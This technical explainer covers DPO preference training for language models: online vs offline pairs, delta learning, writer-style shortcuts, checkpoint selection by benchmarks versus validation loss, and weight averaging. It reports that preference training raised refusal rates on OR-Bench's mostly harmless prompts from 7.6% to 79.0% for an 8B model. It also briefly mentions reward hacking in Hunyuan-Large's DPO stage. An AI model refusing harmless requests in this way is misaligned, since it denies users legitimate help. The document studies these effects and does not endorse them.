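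The same online settings that lowered the older 70B model's coding score by 16 points caused no such drop with this checkpoint, so the starting checkpoint matters as well as the model's size. Broken answers are also less likely to have caused the earlier shortening, because this checkpoint produced even more of them and its answers became only 22 tokens shorter.

For the release, the team ran offline DPO and then online DPO, with β = 0.1 and half the 8B learning rate. The released model averaged 495 tokens per answer, and 3.3% of its outputs were degenerate, compared with 10.6% after offline DPO alone. The online stage probably accounts for most of this improvement. It also seems to have repaired the damage to instruction following, where the score rose from 84.1 after offline DPO to 87.8 in the released model.

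The 70B model's scores still fell between reinforcement learning and release, from 75.2 to 66.7 on BIG-Bench Hard and from 91.8 to 88.6 on HumanEval.

Refusals changed far more. OR-Bench's prompts resemble harmful requests but are mostly harmless. On its hard subset, preference training raised the 8B model's refusal rate from 7.6% to 79.0% and the 70B model's from 24.7% to 67.6%. Some of these prompts deserve a refusal, so the increase is more informative than the final rate.

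The 8B model wrote every answer it trained on, so its caution can't have come from other writers. The judge must have preferred the model's more cautious answers often enough to make caution a habit. About a tenth of the prompts came from safety datasets, which may have contributed, but the team doesn't identify a cause. Online DPO keeps other writers' habits out of the preference pairs, but the judge's preferences still affect every pair.

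### Strong results with outside pairs

Pairs from outside models can work well even without a judge. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* proposes that training depends on the difference in quality between the two answers, and that the chosen answer needn't be especially good. For their best dataset, the researchers took 264,806 prompts from the Tülu 3 data and always preferred the answer of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. They found pairs in which only the larger model was right on mathematics and coding prompts, and pairs in which it gave more detail on factual questions.

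Ai2 built Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs the same way, but with a much wider size gap between the two models that wrote the answers. *Olmo 3* reports scores for each training stage, and DPO raised 14 of 17 for the 32B Think model, including LiveCodeBench from 75.8 to 81.9 and AIME 2025 from 66.2 to 70.7. For the 7B Think model, 11 scores rose and six fell.

Both Think models got worse at following instructions. IFEval scores fell from 83.9 to 80.6 at 32B and from 77.9 to 75.9 at 7B, where the typical variation between runs is about 0.9 points. Scores on a second test, IFBench, also fell at both sizes. Apertus 1.5 70B had the same weakness after offline DPO. For Olmo 3, reinforcement learning made up the loss, and the finished models scored 89.0 and 88.2 on IFEval.

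Pan and colleagues disagree that the gap between answers matters most. They used a reward model to sort answers by quality and built datasets that varied one side of the pair at a time. Improving the chosen answers while holding the gap roughly constant raised the AlpacaEval score by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers identical raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. On prompts from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations, training on low-quality chosen answers cut the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5, while training on the best chosen answers cut it to 72.3.

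The two positions can be reconciled, since a mediocre chosen answer can be enough to improve a model and a better one usually improves it more. In Pan's experiments, low-quality chosen answers from UltraFeedback raised the AlpacaEval chat score from 12.7 to 25.8, and the best ones raised it to 36.5.

### When the model learns the writer's style

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) challenge the strong-weak method more directly in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They kept the prompts of an OLMo 2 preference dataset, whose answer pairs came from many models and an AI judge, and replaced the answers with those of a single pair of models, one larger and one smaller. They then trained the OLMo 2 1B SFT checkpoint on the original data and on the single-pair versions. The original data raised its average score over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. The single-pair versions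 lowered it by 0.1 on average, and IFEval, which had gained 7.8 points with the original data, fell by 0.3.

Six other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, had similar results. All six improved when trained on the original data, but with answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, three got worse and the others improved much less or not at all. A wider gap between the models that generated the answers didn't solve the problem. The pairs that lagged behind the original data included Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, which Ai2 used.

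Curci and colleagues blame habits that reveal which model wrote an answer. If the strong writer shows some feature f in a share p_s of its answers and the weak writer in a share p_r, then a rule that looks only at that feature picks the chosen answer with accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc}_f=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\left|p_s-p_r\right|$$

For example, if the strong writer uses headings in 70% of its answers and the weak one in 30%, headings alone identify the chosen answer 70% of the time. More data from the same two writers doesn't change this. With many writers, one that often uses headings will sometimes have its answer rejected, so headings predict the chosen answer less reliably.

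The measurements fit this account. On arithmetic problems, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, separated one pair of writers perfectly and another fairly well. During training, preference accuracy was about 27% higher on single-pair data than on the original data, even though the resulting models were worse. The researchers didn't retrain with the style differences removed, so they haven't proved that style caused the poor results.

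One experiment tested whether using answers from more models would help. For three of the four models trained, answers from nine models, ranked by benchmark scores instead of by a judge, worked better than single pairs. The average gain for Gemma 2 2B, for instance, rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. All four still did worse than with the original judged data, so the variety of models supplying answers explains only part of the difference.

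These results don't overturn Ai2's. One of the Olmo 3 models, at 32B, was larger than any that Curci's team trained. Ai2 also used both strong-weak pairs and judged pairs for the Instruct model, after finding that their gains were complementary. Neither study tested online DPO, so we can't tell from them whether the model's own answers would have worked better.

Even when many models generate the answers, there can be strong clues to which model wrote each one. For the Apertus offline data, 24 models answered every prompt, but three small ones wrote 73% of the rejected answers and three large Qwen models wrote 49% of the chosen ones. One of those Qwen models, Qwen3-235B, also judged the answers. Before training, developers can check for these clues by fitting a simple classifier to the length and formatting of the two answers, separately for each type of prompt. If it identifies the chosen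 answer almost every time, they can add more models or sample answers from the SFT checkpoint, both of which take far less compute than a full online run.

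## How is the released checkpoint chosen, and does averaging checkpoints help?

A sweep over DPO settings produces several finished models, some of them worse than the SFT checkpoint. Choosing well among them can stop a damaged model from reaching users.

Ai2 chose the Olmo 3 checkpoints by comparing benchmark scores and then reading the models' answers. The evidence suggests that benchmark scores are a better guide than validation loss, although a model can lose a skill and still have a good average score. Some developers also average the weights of several checkpoints. This has worked well in pretraining, but there is little evidence that it helps with DPO.

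### How Ai2 chose the Olmo 3 checkpoints

Ai2 trained candidates with different learning rates and dataset sizes and scored them on a suite of benchmarks. The team then asked the best candidates a series of test questions and read the answers, a step that *Olmo 3* calls "vibe tests". For the 32B model, a full learning-rate sweep took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run. Evaluation took 10% to 20% of the computing budget while Ai2 was developing the 7B recipe.

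Reading answers can catch faults that scores miss. When training the 7B and 32B Instruct models with reinforcement learning, Ai2 tried limits of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens per answer on each. The limit hardly changed the benchmark scores, but testers noticed undesirable behavior in the 7B model with the 16,000-token limit and in the 32B model with the 8,000-token limit. Ai2 doesn't describe the behavior, so outsiders can't repeat the judgement.

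For the Instruct models, Ai2 put off the final choice of DPO checkpoint until after reinforcement learning, which it ran from two candidates. One had the best average score, and the other scored slightly lower but gave better answers in the hand tests. Ai2 then ranked the resulting checkpoints by average score, broke ties by giving more weight to benchmarks on which longer answers don't help, and did another round of hand tests. Waiting made sense because the DPO model with shorter answers overtook the other during reinforcement learning.

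### Losses that an average hides

Ai2 published scores after every stage for four models. These are some of the scores that fell during DPO, with two AlpacaEval scores for comparison:

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B Instruct, AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B Instruct, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| 32B Instruct, IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
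| 32B Think, AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B Think, IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 |
| 7B Think, MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| 7B Think, IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| 7B Instruct, LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |

DPO raised 18 of the 32B Instruct model's 20 scores, and their average rose from 52.1 to 61.4. The safety score fell by 3.2 points, but that lowers an average of 20 scores by only 0.16, so a developer who looked only at the average would miss the drop.

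DPO lowered 13 scores across the four models, and reinforcement learning then raised 12 of them above their SFT level. The exception was the 32B Instruct model's safety score, which regained only 0.6 of the 3.2 points it had lost. This may be partly because the reinforcement learning data had no separate safety portion. That can't be the whole reason, because the 32B Think model's safety score rose from 65.3 to 68.8 during reinforcement learning and reached 83.6 when Ai2 extended the run.

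Even if a model later recovers from a loss, it might have done better still without it. Some evidence on this comes from Ai2, which ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. The run from SFT reached 82.8 on IFEval and the run from DPO reached 82.3, so the two-point gap had nearly closed. Over ten benchmarks, the run from DPO averaged 74.1 and the run from SFT averaged 71.9. These are single evaluations, but they suggest that DPO was worth the temporary loss in instruction following.

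Later training can also erase the gains from DPO. The 32B Think model's AlpacaEval score rose 9.5 points during DPO, then fell 4.4 points during reinforcement learning. After the extended run, it was 69.1, the same as after SFT. It makes little sense to pick a DPO checkpoint for its chat score if a stage like this follows.

Two candidates with nearly the same average can also have quite different strengths. In a development experiment, Ai2 compared DPO on delta-learning pairs with DPO on pairs judged by a GPT model. The two models averaged 57.6 and 57.4 over nine benchmarks, but the first scored 79.1 on MATH and 78.6 on IFEval, while the second scored 72.6 and 82.3. With averages this close, a developer has to decide which skill matters more.

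### How large a loss has to be

A model's score on a benchmark varies from run to run because the model samples its answers at random. Ai2 measured this variation by testing 14 models three times each. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points on GPQA, 1.2 on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval, but only 0.25 on MATH and 0.2 on MMLU.

The 7B Think model lost 2.0 points on both MATH and IFEval. The loss is about eight times the typical variation for MATH but only a little over twice that for IFEval, so the MATH loss is much less likely to be due to chance. A rule that uses the same threshold for every benchmark, such as "ignore any change under two points", would miss this difference.

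The size of the 32B Think model's drop in IFEval score is uncertain because two tables in *Olmo 3* report different figures. One shows a fall of 3.3 points, from 83.9 to 80.6, and the other a fall of 1.4 points, from 83.7 to 82.3. Only the larger drop is clearly outside the usual variation. The drop on IFBench is the same in both tables.

### Why validation loss is a poor guide

The selection method that takes the least compute is to pick the candidate with the lowest DPO loss on held-out preference pairs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* studies five Qwen3 sizes and measures how much a developer would lose by choosing this way.

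The researchers first put all benchmarks on a common scale. They subtracted each benchmark's mean over the candidates, divided by its standard deviation, and averaged the results for each candidate. They then calculated regret:

$$\text{regret} = \frac{\text{best score} - \text{chosen score}}{\text{best score} - \text{worst score}}$$

Suppose three settings have average scores of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4, and the second has the lowest validation loss. Its score is 0.4 below the best, and the gap between the best and worst scores is 1.0, so choosing it has a regret of 0.4. Regret is always 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst.

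Choosing by validation loss gave a mean regret of 0.53 over all 11 benchmarks, with 0.50 on the fixed-answer benchmarks and 0.62 on the chat ones. Picking at random would give about 0.5 if the candidates' scores were spread evenly between best and worst, so choosing by loss was no better than guessing. For the smallest model, choosing this way gave the worst setting for chat.

Since β changes the scale of the loss, the researchers also ranked learning rates separately within each β. The correlation between lower loss and better benchmark scores then ranged from −0.67 at 0.6B to 0.67 at 14B, and was weak at the sizes in between. These correlations are rough because each β had only a few learning rates, but they don't suggest that holding β fixed makes loss a reliable guide to benchmark scores.

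Preference accuracy on the training pairs did no better overall. Within each β, it ranked the settings almost perfectly for the two smallest models, with correlations of 0.95 and 1.00, but the correlations for the three larger models were −0.23, −0.40 and 0.11. A developer who tested this shortcut on a small model could therefore wrongly conclude that it works for larger ones.

Validation loss looked better in an earlier automatic search by the same researchers, which used the loss to guide its choice of 20 settings per model size. The lowest-loss setting had a mean regret of 0.21 over all benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. One likely reason is that this search covered a much wider range of settings. Regret depends on the worst candidate, so a single terrible run makes every other choice look good. In the small example, adding a fourth setting with a score of −4.4 would cut the regret of the same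 choice from 0.4 to 0.08. Validation loss may be able to rule out terrible settings but not rank reasonable ones. The two sets of runs also started from different SFT checkpoints, so the comparison isn't exact.

### Which benchmarks should decide

Benchmarks are a better basis for the choice, but they don't all point the same way. For each pair of benchmarks, the Qwen3 researchers calculated how well the two rankings of settings agreed:

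| Model size | Average correlation between chat benchmarks | Average correlation between fixed-answer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| 1.7B | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 4B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.63 | −0.10 |

The chat benchmarks agree with one another much more than the fixed-answer benchmarks do, so a choice based on chat depends less on which chat benchmark the developer runs. This agreement doesn't make them more accurate, because the same model judged all four and its biases alone could produce it. The fixed-answer benchmarks test skills as different as arithmetic and physical common sense, and a setting that suits one may not suit another.

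To check how much the choice of judge affected the results, the researchers had a second model, Gemma 4 31B, grade the same answers. For models with 1.7B parameters or more, the two judges' overall rankings correlated at 0.90 to 0.98. At 0.6B the correlation was −0.27, perhaps because the answers were too similar to tell apart. Two judges can still share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

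Choosing a release by one chat score is risky because chat benchmarks can rank the same models differently. Many model reports rely on AlpacaEval, but for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, its ranking of nine settings was negatively correlated with those of the other three chat benchmarks (−0.17 to −0.42), while the correlations among those three were high (0.87 to 0.95). The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that AlpacaEval's format is the cause, because it is the only one of the four in which the judge gives its verdict as a single token with no reasoning.

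The two groups of benchmarks also favored very different learning rates for the larger models, so the weight given to each group partly determines which model a developer releases. In an equal average of all 11 benchmarks, the seven with fixed answers carry most of the weight. Giving the two groups equal weight instead halved the chosen learning rate at 4B and lowered it from 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ at 8B.

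They also redrew the set of 11 benchmarks at random many times, allowing repeats, and checked whether the same setting still won. It won in 48% to 71% of the draws, depending on model size, so another reasonable choice of benchmarks would often have led to a different model.

Putting the benchmarks on a common scale can give small differences too much weight. If all candidates score within a point of each other on some benchmark, most of that spread may be noise, yet the benchmark counts as much as one on which they differ by 30 points. A developer can avoid this by setting a maximum acceptable drop in score for each important skill before seeing the results, then choosing the candidate with the best average among those within the limits. A two-point limit on the drop in safety score would have ruled out the DPO checkpoint of Olmo 3's 32B Instruct model.

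### Choosing before the runs finish

Scoring checkpoints partway through training saves computing time if the early ranking resembles the final one, as it did about 30% of the way through the main Qwen3 runs. When the researchers trained on UltraFeedback instead, the chat rankings at the same point had correlations of 0.65 to 0.85 with the final ones. The early correlations were unsteady, though, and the 1.7B model's rose from only 0.08 at step 96 to 0.72 at step 144. In the Llama experiments, the setting that led at about 20% of training was also the best at the end for the 3B and 8B models. The 1B model's best setting didn't take the lead until step 1,400 of about 2,000, but choosing at the 20% mark would have resulted in a regret of only 0.145.

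Early scores can help narrow the candidates, but they don't justify releasing an early checkpoint, because the learning rate is still high. It was about 78% of its peak when these runs were 30% complete. A developer who wants a shorter run should train one whose learning-rate schedule ends at that earlier point. Ai2 effectively did this when it varied the dataset size.

The researchers also simulated automatic search methods, which use the results of earlier runs to pick the next setting. With time for eight full runs on each of two parallel workers, several methods did modestly better than trying settings at random, though not at every model size. With time for about two full runs in total, none did detectably better. Most developers who can do only a handful of runs would gain little from these methods.

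### Selecting and reporting on the same tests

When a developer picks the candidate with the highest score and publishes that score, it will tend to overstate the candidate's performance, because the highest score is partly due to luck. A rough estimate from Ai2's noise measurements is that the highest GPQA score among nine equally good candidates would be about 2.2 points too high on average.

The error is much smaller for an average of many benchmarks. Over the 14 benchmarks whose variation Ai2 reports, the noise in the average is about 0.18 points if the errors are independent. The best of nine equal candidates would then look only about 0.3 points too good. Such luck can't explain a gain of several points in the average, and testing the winner again removes the overestimate.

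Over months of development, a team keeps the data and settings that raise its benchmark scores, and some of those choices will suit the benchmarks' particular questions more than the skills they are meant to test. Repeated testing on the same benchmarks can't remove this second problem, so the team also needs tests that play no part in its decisions.

For Tülu 3, Ai2 divided its benchmarks into a development set, which guided the recipe, and an unseen set, which tested the same kinds of skill in different ways. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues likewise kept six benchmarks out of checkpoint selection. But most of the stage scores for Olmo 3 come from the same suite that Ai2 used to choose its checkpoints. The differences between stages are often too large for this selection to explain, but it may account for some of the small gains.

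One Olmo 3 result is a useful exception. Ai2 uses IFEval as its development test of instruction following and IFBench as its unseen test. During DPO, the 32B Instruct model's IFEval score fell by 0.4 points while its IFBench score rose from 29.7 to 36.3. A developer who looked only at IFEval would have concluded that DPO did not improve instruction following.

IFBench is a less independent test of the finished models because Ai2's reinforcement learning data used instruction types from IFEval and from a training set released with IFBench. The test instructions are new to the finished models, but they are built like the ones used in training. The gains from reinforcement learning, such as the 32B Think model's rise from 34.4 to 47.6, may therefore not carry over fully to requests that real users write.

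### What weight averaging does

Sometimes a developer doesn't have to choose between two good checkpoints. If both come from the same starting model, averaging them weight by weight usually gives a working model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. This works because when two models are trained from the same starting weights, the points between their final weights also tend to perform well. Two models trained separately from scratch generally can't be combined like this.

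The effect of averaging depends on which checkpoints are averaged. Averaging checkpoints from separate training runs preserves changes that both runs made and shrinks changes that only one made. If θ₁ is the DPO model and θ₂ is the SFT checkpoint it started from, averaging keeps only part of the change that DPO made to each weight, such as 70% when λ = 0.7. The averaged model would probably regain some skills lost during DPO and give up some of the gains.

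The clearest before-and-after scores come from an earlier stage of training. Near the end of pretraining, Ai2 ran two parallel runs for the 32B Olmo 3 model and averaged them:

| Group of tests | First run | Second run | Average of their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.8 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Coding | 38.4 | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| Science, multiple choice | 74.6 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Other subjects, multiple choice | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
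| Questions with written answers | 78.9 | 78.9 | 79.4 |

The averaged model beat both runs in every group. But initial experiments with the 7B model from the same family showed no similar gain, so Ai2 used a single run for that model.

Ai2 also averaged checkpoints just before DPO. The Think models' SFT checkpoint was a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates. For Llama 3, Meta averaged models from runs with different data or settings at the DPO stage itself, but did not publish the averaging weights or a comparison with the best single run.

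Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3 became worse at handling long documents during post-training, so the developers merged the post-trained model with an earlier checkpoint that still handled them well. This approach suits developers who know which skill has declined and have kept a checkpoint from before the decline.

### Averaging while the model trains

Developers can also average over the course of a single run. An exponential moving average keeps a second copy of the weights and updates it after every step t:

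$$\bar\theta_t = \gamma\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_t$$

With γ = 0.99, the copy reflects roughly the last 100 steps, so a few bad updates have little effect on it. Tencent used a moving average in the DPO stage of Hunyuan-Large to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers, and to reduce the loss of earlier skills. Tencent did not publish its value for γ or results from a run without the average.

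*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of protecting a model's skills. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team, trained three models on UltraFeedback with standard DPO and tested methods including a moving average, a one-time average of the DPO model with its SFT checkpoint, and a new method that merges at every step.

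The new method starts from the change that SFT made to the base model, τ = θ_SFT − θ_base. After each ordinary DPO update Δθ, it adds a tiny amount of that change:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta\theta) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

F keeps a random share of the entries and sets the rest to zero. The extra term pushes the model further in the direction that SFT had already taken, not back toward the SFT checkpoint. The best α in the researchers' tests was 5 × 10⁻⁷, so over 2,000 steps the push adds up to at most a thousandth of the original SFT change.

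The table shows how each method's scores differ from plain DPO's. The skill average covers seven groups, including mathematics, coding and reading:

| Method and measure | Qwen1.5 1.8B | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average, skills | 0.0 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Moving average, AlpacaEval | −0.10 | +1.24 | +0.34 |
| One-time average with SFT, skills | +0.2 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| One-time average with SFT, AlpacaEval | −0.96 | −1.65 | +0.02 |
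| Merging at every step, skills | +0.5 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Merging at every step, AlpacaEval | +0.05 | +0.28 | +1.57 |

The moving average made little difference to skills. The one-time average brought both Qwen models' AlpacaEval scores below those of their SFT checkpoints, and it didn't improve the 7B model's average skill score. More complex ways of combining the two sets of weights did somewhat better on skills, but they also reduced both Qwen models' chat performance.

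Of these three methods, only merging at every step raised both measures for all three models. The result is less impressive because plain DPO did almost no overall damage in these runs. It left the skill average unchanged for the smallest model and raised it by 1.1 and 0.3 points for the others. The gains are also concentrated. For Llama 3 8B, most of the improvement comes from a test of whether the model slips into another language, where its score rose by 6.6 points, while its coding score fell by 1.3.

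With α = 0, the method only drops random parts of each update, much like an older technique called ChildTuning. The researchers also tested ChildTuning, and those results are the closest thing to an ablation of the merging term. ChildTuning raised the skill average by 0.3 for the smallest model and 0.2 for Llama 3 8B. For Qwen1.5 7B, the paper reports a gain of 2.5, but the seven group scores average to a loss of 0.5, so the reported gain is probably an error. If so, the merging term helped all three models despite being small.

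The method seems most useful when other safeguards are weak. Lu and colleagues tested a variant on Qwen1.5 7B and found that it performed about the same as plain DPO at the usual β of 0.1. When they lowered β to 0.001, plain DPO cut the model's MT-Bench score from about 7.0 to 6.25, while the variant kept it above 6.9. A developer who already uses a sensible β and learning rate may gain little from the method.

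The method also adds a setting, α, that can do harm. With the wrong value, the skill average fell from about 42 at the best value to 7.4, and the MT-Bench score fell to 1.0, the lowest possible. The method needs extra memory for the SFT change, and it doesn't work with LoRA unless the SFT stage used LoRA too. With IPO, a relative of DPO, both variants of the method scored lower on skills than ordinary training.

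Averaging finished checkpoints takes far less compute to try, since a sweep has already produced them and combining them needs no further training. A developer can average the best two or three DPO checkpoints, compare the result with each of them on benchmarks not used to select them, and keep it only if it scores better. None of the developers described here has published that comparison for a DPO stage.
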